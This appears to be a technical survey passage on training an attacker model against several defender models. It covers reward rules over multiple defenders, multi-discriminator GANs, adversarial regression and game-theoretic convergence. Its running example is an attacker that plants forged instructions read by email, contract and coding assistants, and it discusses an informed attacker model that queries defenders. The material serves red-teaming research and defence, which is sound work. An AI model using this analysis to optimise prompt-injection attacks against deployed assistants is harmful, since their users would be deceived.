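The third game instead compares two players on the number where they are closest, and the higher number wins. With two numbers per player, (40, 50) loses to (10, 60) because they are closest on the second number and 60 beats 50. But (10, 60) loses to (20, 40) because they are closest on the first number and 20 beats 10. Each new player beats the one before it, but (20, 40) is worse than (40, 50) on both numbers. Noble points out that selection in this game can push the players' true quality down, which is worse than random drift. An attacker could similarly beat each new defender while getting worse against defenders in general.

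### Language models in *Digital Red Queen*

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these effects in Core War, a game in which short programs called *warriors* share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini writes and revises warriors, and a search procedure looks for one that does well in a battle with the frozen winners of all previous rounds.

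The researchers did 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They then tested the winners on 317 unseen human-written warriors and measured each winner's *generality*, the share of these opponents it beat or tied.

Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each new warrior faced only the previous winner. This is global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, because the human-written warriors came from outside the runs. Training against more past winners did reduce cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three winners in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, and found 77% fewer when warriors trained against up to ten past winners than when they trained against only the last one.

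The warriors' pattern of results against the human-written opponents also changed less and less from round to round. If the pattern followed the researchers' fitted curve, it would take an exponential number of rounds to settle completely. Part of the slowdown comes from the method, since the newest winner is one of two opponents in round 2 but only one of ten in round 10. Slower change therefore doesn't mean the warriors were close to the best possible strategy.

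This is good evidence that training against an archive can produce general skill, but only indirect evidence about co-training, because GPT-4.1 mini's weights never changed and both sides were the same kind of program, not separate attackers and defenders.

### What changes with several defenders

With the email, contract and coding assistants from the earlier example, three checkpoints on each side give 27 success rates instead of nine. Averaging over the assistants can hide a severe failure in one of them. An attacker that succeeds 40% of the time against each assistant has the same average as one that succeeds 10% of the time against the email and contract assistants and always against the coding assistant.

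The average also depends on which defenders are in the test. If the company adds two more copies of the coding assistant, the second attacker's average rises from 40% to 64%, though the attacker hasn't changed. A related problem arises in games with cycles, where a single player's score can be misleading. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) deals with this by measuring the performance of whole populations.

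It also matters whether one attacker beats many defenders or many attackers each beat a few. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against 294 human-written opponents, one opponent per run. For 96.3% of the opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. The average evolved warrior won or tied against only 27.9%. A developer looking for every weakness might need only a collection of specialists, but the 96.3% figure would greatly overstate the skill of any one of them.

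Nolfi and Floreano argue that facing several opposing populations should make cycling less likely, because a sudden change of strategy would have to work against all of them. Their experiment instead varied the arena, with five environments and a single opposing population. Some runs showed clear progress, but on average performance rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations. Noble's slides give a biological parallel: crustaceans evolved hard shells in response to many predators with different ways of breaking them, and such general defences tend to be more robust than an adaptation to one parasite. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with an experiment on one attacker and several learning defenders.

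Researchers need to test the attacker against defenders it never trained against, to separate general skill from familiarity with particular defenders. Suppose its success against the three assistants it trained against rises from 40% to 80%, while its success against a calendar assistant kept out of training stays at 25%. The attacker has mostly learned how to attack those three assistants. If its success against the calendar assistant also rises, it has probably learned something more general, unless all four assistants are built on the same model and share its weaknesses. A good held-out set therefore includes defenders built on other models. If the attacker can query a defender before submitting its attack, as GPT-Red can, every checkpoint also needs the same query limit. Otherwise, the effect of extra queries during the test could look like progress in training.

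## How results against several defenders become one reward

When researchers test an attacker, averaging its results over several defenders can hide a severe weakness in one of them. The rule for combining results matters more during training, because it sets the reward and so determines which attacks become more probable.

Suppose the attacker can write two kinds of planted instruction for the email, contract and coding assistants. Attack A exploits a quirk of the email assistant, so it succeeds 90% of the time against that assistant and 10% of the time against each of the other two. Attack B succeeds 40% of the time against each of the three.

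| Reward rule | Attack A | Attack B | Attack that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defender drawn at random each time | 0.37 on average | 0.40 on average | B |
| Mean over all three | 0.37 | 0.40 | B |
| Minimum (the attack must beat all three) | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Maximum (beating one is enough) | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |

The first two rules give the same average reward, and a sum over the defenders is three times the mean, so it ranks the attacks in the same order. Under all three rules, A and B are close enough that a small change in the population reverses their order. If the training program draws the email assistant more than three-eighths of the time, instead of a third, A earns more than B. The minimum and maximum don't depend on how many copies of each assistant the population contains, but each uses only one of the three results.

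The table applies the minimum and maximum to success rates, which a training program can only estimate by repeating each attack. Applying the rule to each attempt is simpler. Under the minimum, a text then earns 1 if it fools all three assistants and 0 otherwise. If the three outcomes are independent, B earns this reward 6.4% of the time and A only 0.9% of the time, so a group of eight attempts has about a 41% chance of containing a success with B and about a 7% chance with A. If none of the eight succeeds, the advantages are all zero and the attacker learns nothing. Under the maximum, a text earns 1 if it fools at least one assistant. A does this 92% of the time, so about half of its groups of eight contain only successes, and the attacker learns nothing from those either. The mean can also be 1/3 or 2/3, so most groups contain some variation to learn from.

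Drawing one defender at a time takes a third as many defender runs per attempt as using all three, but it adds noise. If the attempts in a group face different defenders, a poor text can get a positive advantage because it faced the easiest one. Using a single defender for each group avoids this, although dividing by the standard deviation then slightly alters the rule for combining results. The standard deviation is 0.3 against a defender that the attacker beats 10% of the time and 0.5 against one that it beats half the time, so the same gain in success rate counts about 1.7 times as much against the first defender.

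### Separate attacks, or one attack for everyone

All of this assumes the attacker must use the same text against every assistant. That is realistic if the planted instruction sits in a shared folder that all three read. But an outsider who sends a message to the email assistant knows which assistant will open it and can tailor the message to that one.

Suppose there are also specialised attacks like A for the contract and coding assistants. An attacker that knows which assistant it faces can use the matching attack and succeed 90% of the time against each of the three, so the mean, minimum and maximum of its success rates are all 0.9. An attacker that has to send the same text to every assistant could pick one of the three specialised attacks at random, but it would beat each assistant only 37% of the time, which is worse than B.

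The rule still affects what an informed attacker learns. If the reward is the maximum, the attacker could stop after learning to beat the email assistant. If the reward is the mean, it gains by learning each of the three attacks, and learning one doesn't require giving up the others, except to the extent that one set of weights has to produce them all. GPT-Red is an informed attacker, so its training provides little evidence about whether a single text can beat a whole population of defenders.

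### Averages and worst cases against frozen classifiers

The clearest measurement of the difference between the mean and the minimum comes from image classifiers. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes to pictures of handwritten digits that would make four classifiers misread them at once. The classifiers were frozen, and the attack was a change to one picture, with no attacker model to train, so the experiment compares the two rules without the complications of learning opponents.

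Let $\delta$ be the change to the picture and $F_i(\delta)$ the attack's loss on classifier $i$, which is high when the attack fails. The usual method minimises the average loss. Wang and colleagues instead solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2,$$

where the numbers $w_i$ are at least 0, add up to 1, and set how much each of the $K$ classifiers counts. The inner maximisation moves importance towards the classifiers that the attack is failing to fool. If $\gamma$ is 0, all the importance goes to the single hardest classifier, which corresponds to the attacker's minimum rule. Wang and colleagues note that this makes the search unstable in practice. A very large $\gamma$ keeps the $w_i$ equal and gives the mean. Values in between give a compromise.

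With equal importance, the attack fooled all four classifiers on 48.17% of the pictures. With adjustable importance, it did so on 90.16%.

| Classifier | Success with equal importance | Success with adjustable importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.95% | 97.53% |
| B | 99.93% | 99.63% |
| C | 58.90% | 92.61% |
| D | 64.97% | 94.19% |
| All four at once | 48.17% | 90.16% |

The attack's success rate fell by about 1 percentage point on the two easy classifiers and rose by about 31 on the two hard ones. The average success rate also rose, from about 81% to 96%. This was possible because the first method optimised the average loss, not the average success rate. The improvement was smaller under other limits on how the attack could change the picture. Under one, success against all four rose from 84.03% to 91.97%.

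In a related test, Wang and colleagues looked for one change that would work on a whole group of pictures against a single classifier. For groups of five and a simple network, adjustable importance raised the share of groups in which all five pictures fooled the network from 38.05% to 53.70%, but lowered the share of individual pictures that fooled it from 79.11% to 72.28%. A developer who reported only the average would conclude that the attack had got worse and miss the large improvement in how often it worked on a whole group.

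These attacks used the classifiers' gradients. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) tested the same idea without them, and the worst-case method again did much better than the averaging method on the hardest target. A language-model attacker could do something similar by training more often against the defenders it rarely beats, but it would still need graded rewards or occasional successes against them to learn from.

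### Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks

Choosing a rule is harder when the opponents learn, and image-generation researchers studied this case years before anyone trained language-model attackers. A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The *generator* turns random noise into images. The *discriminator* receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, so their roles are roughly those of attacker and defender.

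Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, trained one generator against several discriminators that were all learning at the same time. If discriminator $k$ gives image $x$ the probability $D_k(x)$ of being real, and the generator turns noise $z$ into the image $G(z)$, the discriminator tries to maximise

$$V_k=\mathbb{E}_x[\log D_k(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D_k(G(z)))].$$

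The first term is high when the discriminator recognises real images, and the second when it rejects generated ones. The generator tries to make some combination of the $V_k$ small. Durugkar and colleagues tried the following combinations.

- **The largest $V_k$.** Only the discriminator that is best at catching the generator counts. This matches the attacker's minimum rule, since the generator does well only if it fools all of them.
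- **The mean.** All discriminators count equally.
- **A softmax-weighted average.** Discriminator $k$ counts in proportion to $e^{sV_k}$, where $s$ is 0 or more. At $s=0$ this is the mean, and as $s$ grows it approaches the largest $V_k$. One version fixed $s$ at 1.
- **A setting that the generator controls.** The generator learns $s$ during training and gets a small bonus for choosing a higher value, meaning harder opponents.

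In the attack example, applying a softmax rule with $s=1$ to the failure rates would reduce A's score from 0.37 to 0.25 and leave B's at 0.40. None of the combinations matches the attacker's maximum rule, under which fooling one discriminator would be enough.

The softer rules are useful because a discriminator can become too good. Early in training the generated images are poor, and a strong discriminator rejects them all with near certainty, which gives the generator almost no information about which changes would help. Earlier GAN training methods changed the generator's objective to address this. Durugkar and colleagues found that with several discriminators they could train reliably on the original objective, because at least one discriminator is likely to be lenient enough for the generator to learn from.

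On handwritten digits, adding discriminators roughly halved the number of training steps the objective took to reach a steady value, and made the objective vary less between runs. This is convergence only in the sense that the objective levelled off. Durugkar and colleagues also report that their generators were robust to mode collapse. They suggest that a generator producing one kind of image would satisfy one discriminator at the expense of the others, but this is more a remark than a controlled result.

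The quality scores are less impressive. *Dropout-GAN* (Mordido, Yang and Meinel, 2018) lists the scores of several versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The *inception score* uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are, and higher is better.

| How the generator combines the discriminators | Two discriminators | Five discriminators |
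|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.88 ± 0.19 | 5.96 ± 0.14 |
| Softmax with $s=1$ | 5.77 ± 0.16 | 6.00 ± 0.19 |
| Generator controls $s$ | 5.54 ± 0.09 | 5.96 ± 0.15 |

A standard GAN with one discriminator scored 5.74 ± 0.17. With five discriminators, the three rules performed almost identically, and their lead over a single discriminator was not much larger than the uncertainty. With two discriminators, letting the generator choose its own difficulty did worse than using one discriminator.

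### What later work on several discriminators found

Mordido and colleagues also tested something close to drawing one defender at a time. After each batch of images, they ignored each discriminator's feedback to the generator with some probability. At probability 0 the generator always learned from all the discriminators, and at probability 1 it learned from a single one chosen at random. The discriminators kept learning even when their feedback was ignored. The table shows the lowest *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) that each generator reached on CIFAR-10. FID measures how far the generated images, as a group, are from the real ones, and lower is better.

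| Number of discriminators | All of them every time | Each with probability one half | One at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106.5 | 103.2 | 104.7 |
| 5 | 95.8 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 88.6 | 93.7 |

A single discriminator gave 104.2. On this dataset and two others, learning from a random half of the discriminators beat learning from all of them or from one chosen at random, for every number of discriminators in the table. Learning from one at random did at least as well as learning from all. All three methods push the generator in nearly the same direction on average, so the difference must come largely from the variation between batches, which prevents the generator from adapting to one fixed set of discriminators. The expected reward is therefore not enough to predict what the generator will learn under a given rule.

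Mordido and colleagues saw clear signs of mode collapse on CIFAR-10 whenever they used a fixed set of discriminators, regardless of its size. That conflicts with the more optimistic report from Durugkar and colleagues. Mordido and colleagues also found that the generator's updates stayed large throughout training with one discriminator. With several, the updates shrank towards zero, but they started shrinking later when there were more discriminators. They attribute this delay to the generator receiving more feedback, some of it contradictory. This doesn't strictly contradict the other finding about speed, which concerns the value of the objective rather than the size of the updates. But it is too simple to say that more opponents make training converge faster.

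Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators*, compared the rules more directly. They point out that if fooling one discriminator makes another harder to fool, a low average can conceal very uneven results. Besides the mean and the softmax rule, they tested two alternatives:

- *Multiple gradient descent* looks for an update that improves the generator's results against every discriminator at once.
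- *Hypervolume maximisation* sets a ceiling slightly above the generator's highest loss. It then gives each discriminator an importance of 1 divided by the gap between its loss and that ceiling. If the losses are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and the ceiling is 0.99, each of the two hard discriminators counts about ten times as much as the easy one.

On handwritten digits with eight discriminators, multiple gradient descent produced the best images and hypervolume maximisation came second, ahead of the mean and the softmax rule. But multiple gradient descent was about seven times slower than hypervolume maximisation, too slow for larger datasets. The generator's updates shrank to a similar size under all four rules, so by that measure every run converged about equally well, even though image quality differed considerably.

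Albuquerque and colleagues found that adding discriminators could make a generator's images much more varied. They used images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many combinations appeared in 10,000 generated images. With hypervolume maximisation, the generator produced about 679 combinations with 8 discriminators and 998 with 16 or 24. An earlier GAN with one discriminator had produced 99. But another earlier method, which shows a single discriminator two images at a time so that it can detect repetition, produced all 1,000, so adding discriminators is one of several remedies for mode collapse. In *microbatchGAN*, Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2020) combine the two ideas by giving each discriminator a different part of every batch and gradually training it to tell that part from the rest. The generator can make this difficult only by varying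 its images.

In one comparison, going from 1 to 24 discriminators improved the FID from 4.22 to 1.89 (on a different scale from the scores above), but each training step took about six times as much computation and over four times as much memory. The comparison doesn't show what a single discriminator would have achieved with the same resources. Each of the 24 discriminators also received the images through its own fixed random transformation, so some of the benefit may come from these differences rather than from the number of discriminators.

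Defenders that learn from the same data may end up alike. *Games of GANs* (Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues, 2021), a survey of game theory applied to GANs, describes the concern that several discriminators with the same design and task will converge to similar decisions. In the worst case they act as one discriminator while using many times the computation, and the choice of reward rule makes no difference.

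Results about GANs carry over to language-model attackers only in part. A GAN's training uses the discriminator's internal workings to calculate how to make an image more convincing, so the generator can learn even when it fails every time. A language-model attacker usually learns only from a reward. A generator trained by reinforcement learning is closer to such an attacker, and *HMAMP* (2024) trains one to design antimicrobial peptides, using several discriminators and hypervolume maximisation. The company with three assistants also wants its defenders to win, whereas GAN developers want the generator to win, with an ideal equilibrium in which no discriminator can tell generated images from real ones.

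### Many learners facing one attack

*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game that focuses on the defenders' interests and requires the attacker to use the same attack against all of them. Its examples are spam and malware, which criminals often write once and send to many organisations. Each organisation trains its own detector, often on similar data.

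The defenders, which Tong and colleagues call learners, use linear regression. Learner $i$ predicts a number, such as how malicious a file is, by multiplying each measured feature of the file by a coefficient and adding up the results. Let $X$ be the features of all the files, $\theta_i$ the learner's coefficients and $y$ the true scores. The attacker changes the features to $X'$ in order to push every prediction towards a target $z$. If a share $\beta$ of the files are attacked, learner $i$ has the cost

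$$c_i=\beta\lVert X'\theta_i-y\rVert^2+(1-\beta)\lVert X\theta_i-y\rVert^2,$$

which is its squared error on altered and unaltered files, in proportion to how common they are. The attacker's cost is

$$c_a=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert X'\theta_i-z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert X'-X\rVert^2.$$

The attacker's reward rule is a sum over the $n$ learners and has two parts. The first measures how far the learners' predictions are from the attacker's target, and the second is a penalty for altering the files, which rises with $\lambda$. The game is not zero-sum, because a learner is scored on how close its predictions are to the truth, while the attacker is scored on how close they are to its target and is penalized for altering the files.

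The learners choose their coefficients first, all at once. The attacker sees them and then chooses $X'$. Game theorists call a game with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*. Setting the derivative of the attacker's cost to zero gives its best response exactly:

$$X^*=\left(\lambda X+z\sum_i\theta_i^\top\right)\left(\lambda I+\sum_i\theta_i\theta_i^\top\right)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With a single file and a single feature, this becomes

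$$x'=\frac{\lambda x+z\sum_i\theta_i}{\lambda+\sum_i\theta_i^2}.$$

Suppose the feature starts at $x=1$, the attacker wants every prediction to be $z=3$, and $\lambda$ and every coefficient equal 1. Against one learner, the attacker changes the feature to $(1+3)/(1+1)=2$. Against three, it changes it to $(1+9)/(1+3)=2.5$. The change is larger because the attacker's objective counts the penalty for altering the feature once but adds up the gains against all three learners. If the true score is 1, each learner's squared error rises from 1 to 2.25, even though no learner has become weaker.

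This effect depends on the sum. If the attacker minimised the mean of its errors plus the same penalty for alteration, the answer would be 2 for any number of identical learners. A sum and a mean rank attacks identically when only success counts, but not when the attacker is also penalised for effort, length or visibility. The sum makes sense for a spammer who earns money from every mailbox.

### The game among the learners

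Since each learner can predict the attacker's best response, $X^*$, Tong and colleagues substitute it into the learners' cost functions. This removes the attacker as a separate player and leaves a game among $n$ learners who choose at the same time. They prove that the learners' choices form a Nash equilibrium of this smaller game if and only if those choices, together with the attacker's best response, form an equilibrium of the original game.

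Because the attack depends on all the learners' coefficients, one learner can protect itself in a way that leaves the others worse off. Suppose one of the three learners in the example lowers its coefficient from 1 to 0.5. The attacker's best response rises from 2.5 to about 2.62, so the other two make larger errors than before. The learner that changed its coefficient now predicts about 1.31 on the altered file, much closer to the true score of 1, but it predicts 0.5 on the unaltered one. Its overall error falls if attackers alter more than about 10% of files.

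The exact costs are hard to work with, because each contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner. Tong and colleagues therefore replace them with upper bounds. They take the learners out of the inverse one at a time and bound what each removal can add to the cost. Some of the leftover terms can't exceed a constant, because the coefficients come from a bounded set, and dropping a constant doesn't change anyone's best choice. The result is

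$$\tilde c_i=\lVert X\theta_i-y\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{\lambda^2}\lVert z-y\rVert^2\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\theta_j^\top\theta_i)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary error on unaltered files. The second penalises learner $i$ for large coefficients and for coefficients that point in the same direction as another learner's, since one alteration can then make both predict wrongly. The penalty grows when attacks are common, when the attacker gives up little by altering a file, or when the attacker's target is far from the truth.

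This approximate game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and in it every learner chooses the same coefficients. An equilibrium with identical choices exists because the learners have the same data and options, and the function each one minimizes is convex (bowl-shaped) in its own coefficients. Tong and colleagues show that there is no other equilibrium by verifying a condition on the second derivatives that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. The condition holds if no feature in the data is a linear combination of the others. The penalty for similarity doesn't make the learners choose different coefficients, because they are all still fitting the same data.

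Each learner can find the equilibrium alone by minimising

$$f(\theta)=\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+\frac{\beta(n+1)}{2\lambda^2}\lVert z-y\rVert^2(\theta^\top\theta)^2.$$

Each learner needs to know how many other learners there are, but not what they choose. The factor $n+1$ makes the penalty three times as large with five learners as with one. In the one-feature example, if half of the files are attacked, a single learner should choose a coefficient of 0.5 and each of three learners about 0.42. Minimising a single learner's exact cost would give about 0.58, so the upper bound leads to a more cautious coefficient than necessary. An equilibrium of the approximate game is not generally an equilibrium of the original one.

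### Five learners on wine, houses and malware

Tong and colleagues tested the method with five learners on three datasets, using half of the data for training and half for testing.

| Dataset | Size | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 1,599 wines with 11 features | Raise quality scores by about 4 points, to at most 10 |
| Boston housing | 506 areas with 13 features | Raise predicted median prices by two standard deviations |
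| PDF malware | 6,000 files, half of them malicious, reduced to 10 features | Lower the malicious files' scores by about 5.3 points out of 10 |

The experiments compared the equilibrium learners with ordinary linear regression and two standard variants, *lasso* and *ridge*, which penalise large coefficients but don't model an attacker. On the wine data, averaged over 50 random splits, the equilibrium learners made clearly smaller errors under attack. The housing and malware results were similar. The equilibrium learners can do worse when nobody attacks, as they did against lasso on unaltered PDF files.

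The theory assumes that the learners know how common attacks are, what they cost and what the attacker wants, but further tests gave the learners wrong estimates. On the wine data, they assumed that 80% of cases were attacked and underestimated the attacker's target, but still did better than the alternatives across a range of true values. On the malware data, overestimating the attacker was safer than underestimating it. With frequent attacks on the housing data, lasso and ridge did worse than regression with no penalty, so penalising large coefficients does not always protect against attacks.

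None of the three alternatives anticipates an attack, so the experiments show the value of preparing for an attacker but don't separate it from the value of taking the other learners into account. Separating the two would require a comparison with learners who each prepare for their own attacker, using the same formula with $n=1$.

Tong and colleagues use a formula for the attacker's best response to compute the equilibrium in advance. By guaranteed convergence, they mean that a standard solver will find the minimum of $f$. They don't claim to know what would happen if the attacker and the five learners started from arbitrary strategies and repeatedly updated against one another.

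## What game theory says about convergence

Players who keep updating against each other can move away from equilibrium even in a game where one attacker and one defender each choose a single number. In the earlier game of forged notices and requests, let $p$ be the probability that the attacker forges a notice and $q$ the probability that the defender checks requests. Let $x=2p-1$ and $y=2q-1$, so both lie between −1 and 1. The attacker's average payoff is then $x\cdot y$, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$, where each side uses its two options equally often.

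### The outward spiral

Suppose both sides learn by *gradient steps*, which change a player's number in proportion to how fast its payoff would rise. The attacker's payoff rises at rate $y$ as $x$ grows, and the defender's rises at rate $-x$ as $y$ grows. If both move at the same moment with step size $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

When we square both equations and add them, the terms containing $x_ty_t$ cancel, which leaves

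$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.5$ and a start at (0.4, 0), the players move to (0.4, −0.2), then (0.3, −0.4), then (0.1, −0.55), and their distance from equilibrium grows from 0.40 to 0.56. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that this happens for any fixed step size. Shrinking the steps during training doesn't bring the players closer to equilibrium, since every factor is still above 1. If the steps shrink fast enough, the players stop moving, but they stop farther from equilibrium than they started. In the game of notices and requests, probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the players eventually spiral out to the edge and keep circling there.

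Now let the attacker play the same $x$ against $n$ defenders, where defender $i$ lowers its own $x\cdot y_i$. If the attacker's reward is the sum, it moves by $\eta s$, where $s$ is the sum of the $y_i$. Each defender moves by $-\eta x$, so $s$ changes by $-n\eta x$. The same algebra gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+\frac{s_{t+1}^2}{n}=(1+n\eta^2)\left(x_t^2+\frac{s_t^2}{n}\right),$$

and the spiral grows by $\sqrt{1+n\eta^2}$ per step. If the attacker's reward is the mean, and each defender still follows its own $x\cdot y_i$, then $x$ and the average of the $y_i$ behave exactly like the two players in the original game. The factor goes back to $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, whatever the number of defenders.

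| Defenders | Growth over 100 steps, summed reward | Growth over 100 steps, mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 4.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 117 times | 1.6 times |

These figures are for $\eta=0.1$ and ignore the limits on probabilities. The difference comes only from the size of the attacker's steps. The difference disappears when training divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, because tripling every reward also triples the standard deviation. Adding defenders doesn't by itself make this game more unstable, but it doesn't make it converge either.

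### Average play and optimistic steps

A player going around in circles has an average position near the centre, which is why average play can converge when the last iterate doesn't. The general argument uses *regret*, the extra payoff a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. Write $u(x,y)$ for the attacker's payoff, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies over $T$ rounds, and $R_A$ and $R_D$ for the regrets of attacker and defender. If payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, adding the two definitions of regret gives

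$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=\frac{R_A+R_D}{T}.$$

The left side is the total that the two players could gain by switching away from their average strategies, so it is zero at an equilibrium. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the right side shrinks to zero. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) gives $\sqrt T$ as the growth rate for standard *no-regret* methods, which are designed to keep regret low against any opponent. At that rate, halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

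Taking turns helps, but the players still circle the equilibrium. If the defender reacts to the attacker's new $x$ instead of the old one, $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant. For any $\eta$ below 2, the players move around a fixed ellipse without approaching the equilibrium or drifting away from it. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that average play in such games approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$, provided that some equilibrium uses every option with positive probability.

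However, a company can't easily deploy average play, because it would have to save many defender checkpoints and pick one at random for each task. Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes less storage, but the resulting network doesn't generally behave like a random choice among the originals.

*Optimistic* gradient methods make the last iterate converge. Each player reacts to a forecast of its opponent's next position, assuming that the opponent will repeat its latest change:

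$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

For steps up to 0.5, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks each time by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, this is about 0.995. After 100 steps the players are about 40% closer to equilibrium, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps would have moved them 64% farther away. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) proves this kind of exponentially fast convergence for every payoff matrix, if the players' numbers have no limits and the step size is suitable. In the game with $n$ defenders and a summed reward, the step size must be below $1/\sqrt{3n}$, which is about 0.58 for one defender and 0.06 for a hundred.

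### One attacker against independent defenders

The game with $n$ copies of $x\cdot y_i$ belongs to the much larger family of *polymatrix games*, in which each player is a point in a network and each connection is a two-player game. A player chooses one strategy, uses it in all of its games, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The attacker and the three assistants form a star, with the attacker in the centre. If the attacker gains exactly what each assistant loses, and no assistant's payoff depends on the other assistants, the payoffs of all four players add up to zero, and the game is a *zero-sum polymatrix game*.

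Cai and Daskalakis (2011) proved that these games keep several useful properties of two-player zero-sum games. If every player uses a no-regret method, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, gives a short proof that an equilibrium can also be found by linear programming, a standard and fast method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program chooses everyone's strategies and a number $w_i$ for each player $i$, making the sum of the $w_i$ as small as possible while keeping each $w_i$ at least as large as the best payoff that player could get by switching. Because the actual payoffs always add up to zero, the best available payoffs can't add up to less than zero, and they add up to exactly zero only at an equilibrium.

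The last iterate can converge in these games too. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) extends results about optimistic methods to zero-sum polymatrix games. According to *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025), linear programming still works with several attackers, as long as no player shares a payoff with others on the same side.

These results apply whether the attacker's reward is the mean or the sum of its results against the defenders, because both rank attacks in the same order and so have the same equilibria. They also hold if a defender earns a bonus for answering harmless requests, as long as the bonus depends only on that defender's behaviour. Subtracting the bonus from the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum again without changing what the attacker should do. This generally doesn't work if the bonus is for finishing a task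 while under attack, because it then depends on both players' choices. The theorem also doesn't cover the minimum and maximum rules, because neither is a sum of separate results against each defender.

The theorem does not give each defender a fixed level of safety. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, called the *value* of the game. Roth (2017) explains in *Convergence of No Regret Dynamics to Equilibrium* that a player can get this payoff even if it has to reveal its strategy first. Cai and colleagues show with a three-player example that in a polymatrix game, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria.

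Their example can be restated in terms of forged notices and requests. Suppose the email assistant can only check notices, while the contract assistant can check either kind. In one equilibrium, the attacker always forges requests and the contract assistant always checks requests. In another, the contract assistant still always checks requests, but the attacker forges notices and requests equally often.

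| | Success against email assistant | Success against contract assistant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker always forges requests | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Attacker mixes both equally | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average is the same because the attacker is at the centre of a star, so the defenders act like a single opponent that minimises the sum of the attacker's gains. The attacker's total therefore has a unique value, but it can be divided among the defenders in different ways. A training run could reach an exact equilibrium and still leave the email assistant defenceless. Defenders also don't necessarily use their safest strategy in equilibrium. The contract assistant's best protection against the worst case is to check each kind half the time, but it doesn't do so in any equilibrium of this game.

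### When one breach counts against everyone

Defenders often aren't independent. If the email and contract assistants can read the same private files, an attacker needs to break only one, and the company may score both as failing whenever either does. Game theorists call this an *adversarial team game*, in which several players with the same payoff face one opponent.

Suppose the attacker puts one forged text in a folder that both assistants read, and each assistant can check for only one kind of forgery. They stop the attack only if both check for the kind the attacker used.

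| How the defenders choose | Attack success against the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|
| Both always check notices | 100% |
| Each chooses at random, independently | 75% |
| Both follow the same coin toss | 50% |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium when the attacker forges requests. If only one assistant switches to checking requests, the other still lets the attack through, so neither can improve the result alone. Training wouldn't move them out of this equilibrium, because all the advantages would be zero.

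The second row is a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, which von Stengel and Koller introduced in 1997. It is the best result the defenders can guarantee when each randomises independently. The third row is better for them, but it requires them to share a source of randomness that the attacker can't see. If they can coordinate this way without limits, they are in effect one player, and the game is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

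Without such coordination, the game has no single value. If the defenders must commit to their probabilities first, they can limit attack success to 75% at best. If the attacker must commit first, the defenders can both check for the more common forgery, and success is 50% at most. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) notes that a team-maxmin equilibrium is the best equilibrium for the team, and that the worst can be far worse. However, a team-maxmin equilibrium is very hard to compute.

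To describe how hard it is to find any Nash equilibrium, theorists use several classes of problem:

- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- *PLS* contains problems of local search, where the goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve.
- *PPAD* contains problems whose solution lies at the end of a path through an enormous network. The path guarantees that a solution exists, but following it may take far too long. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is one of these problems.
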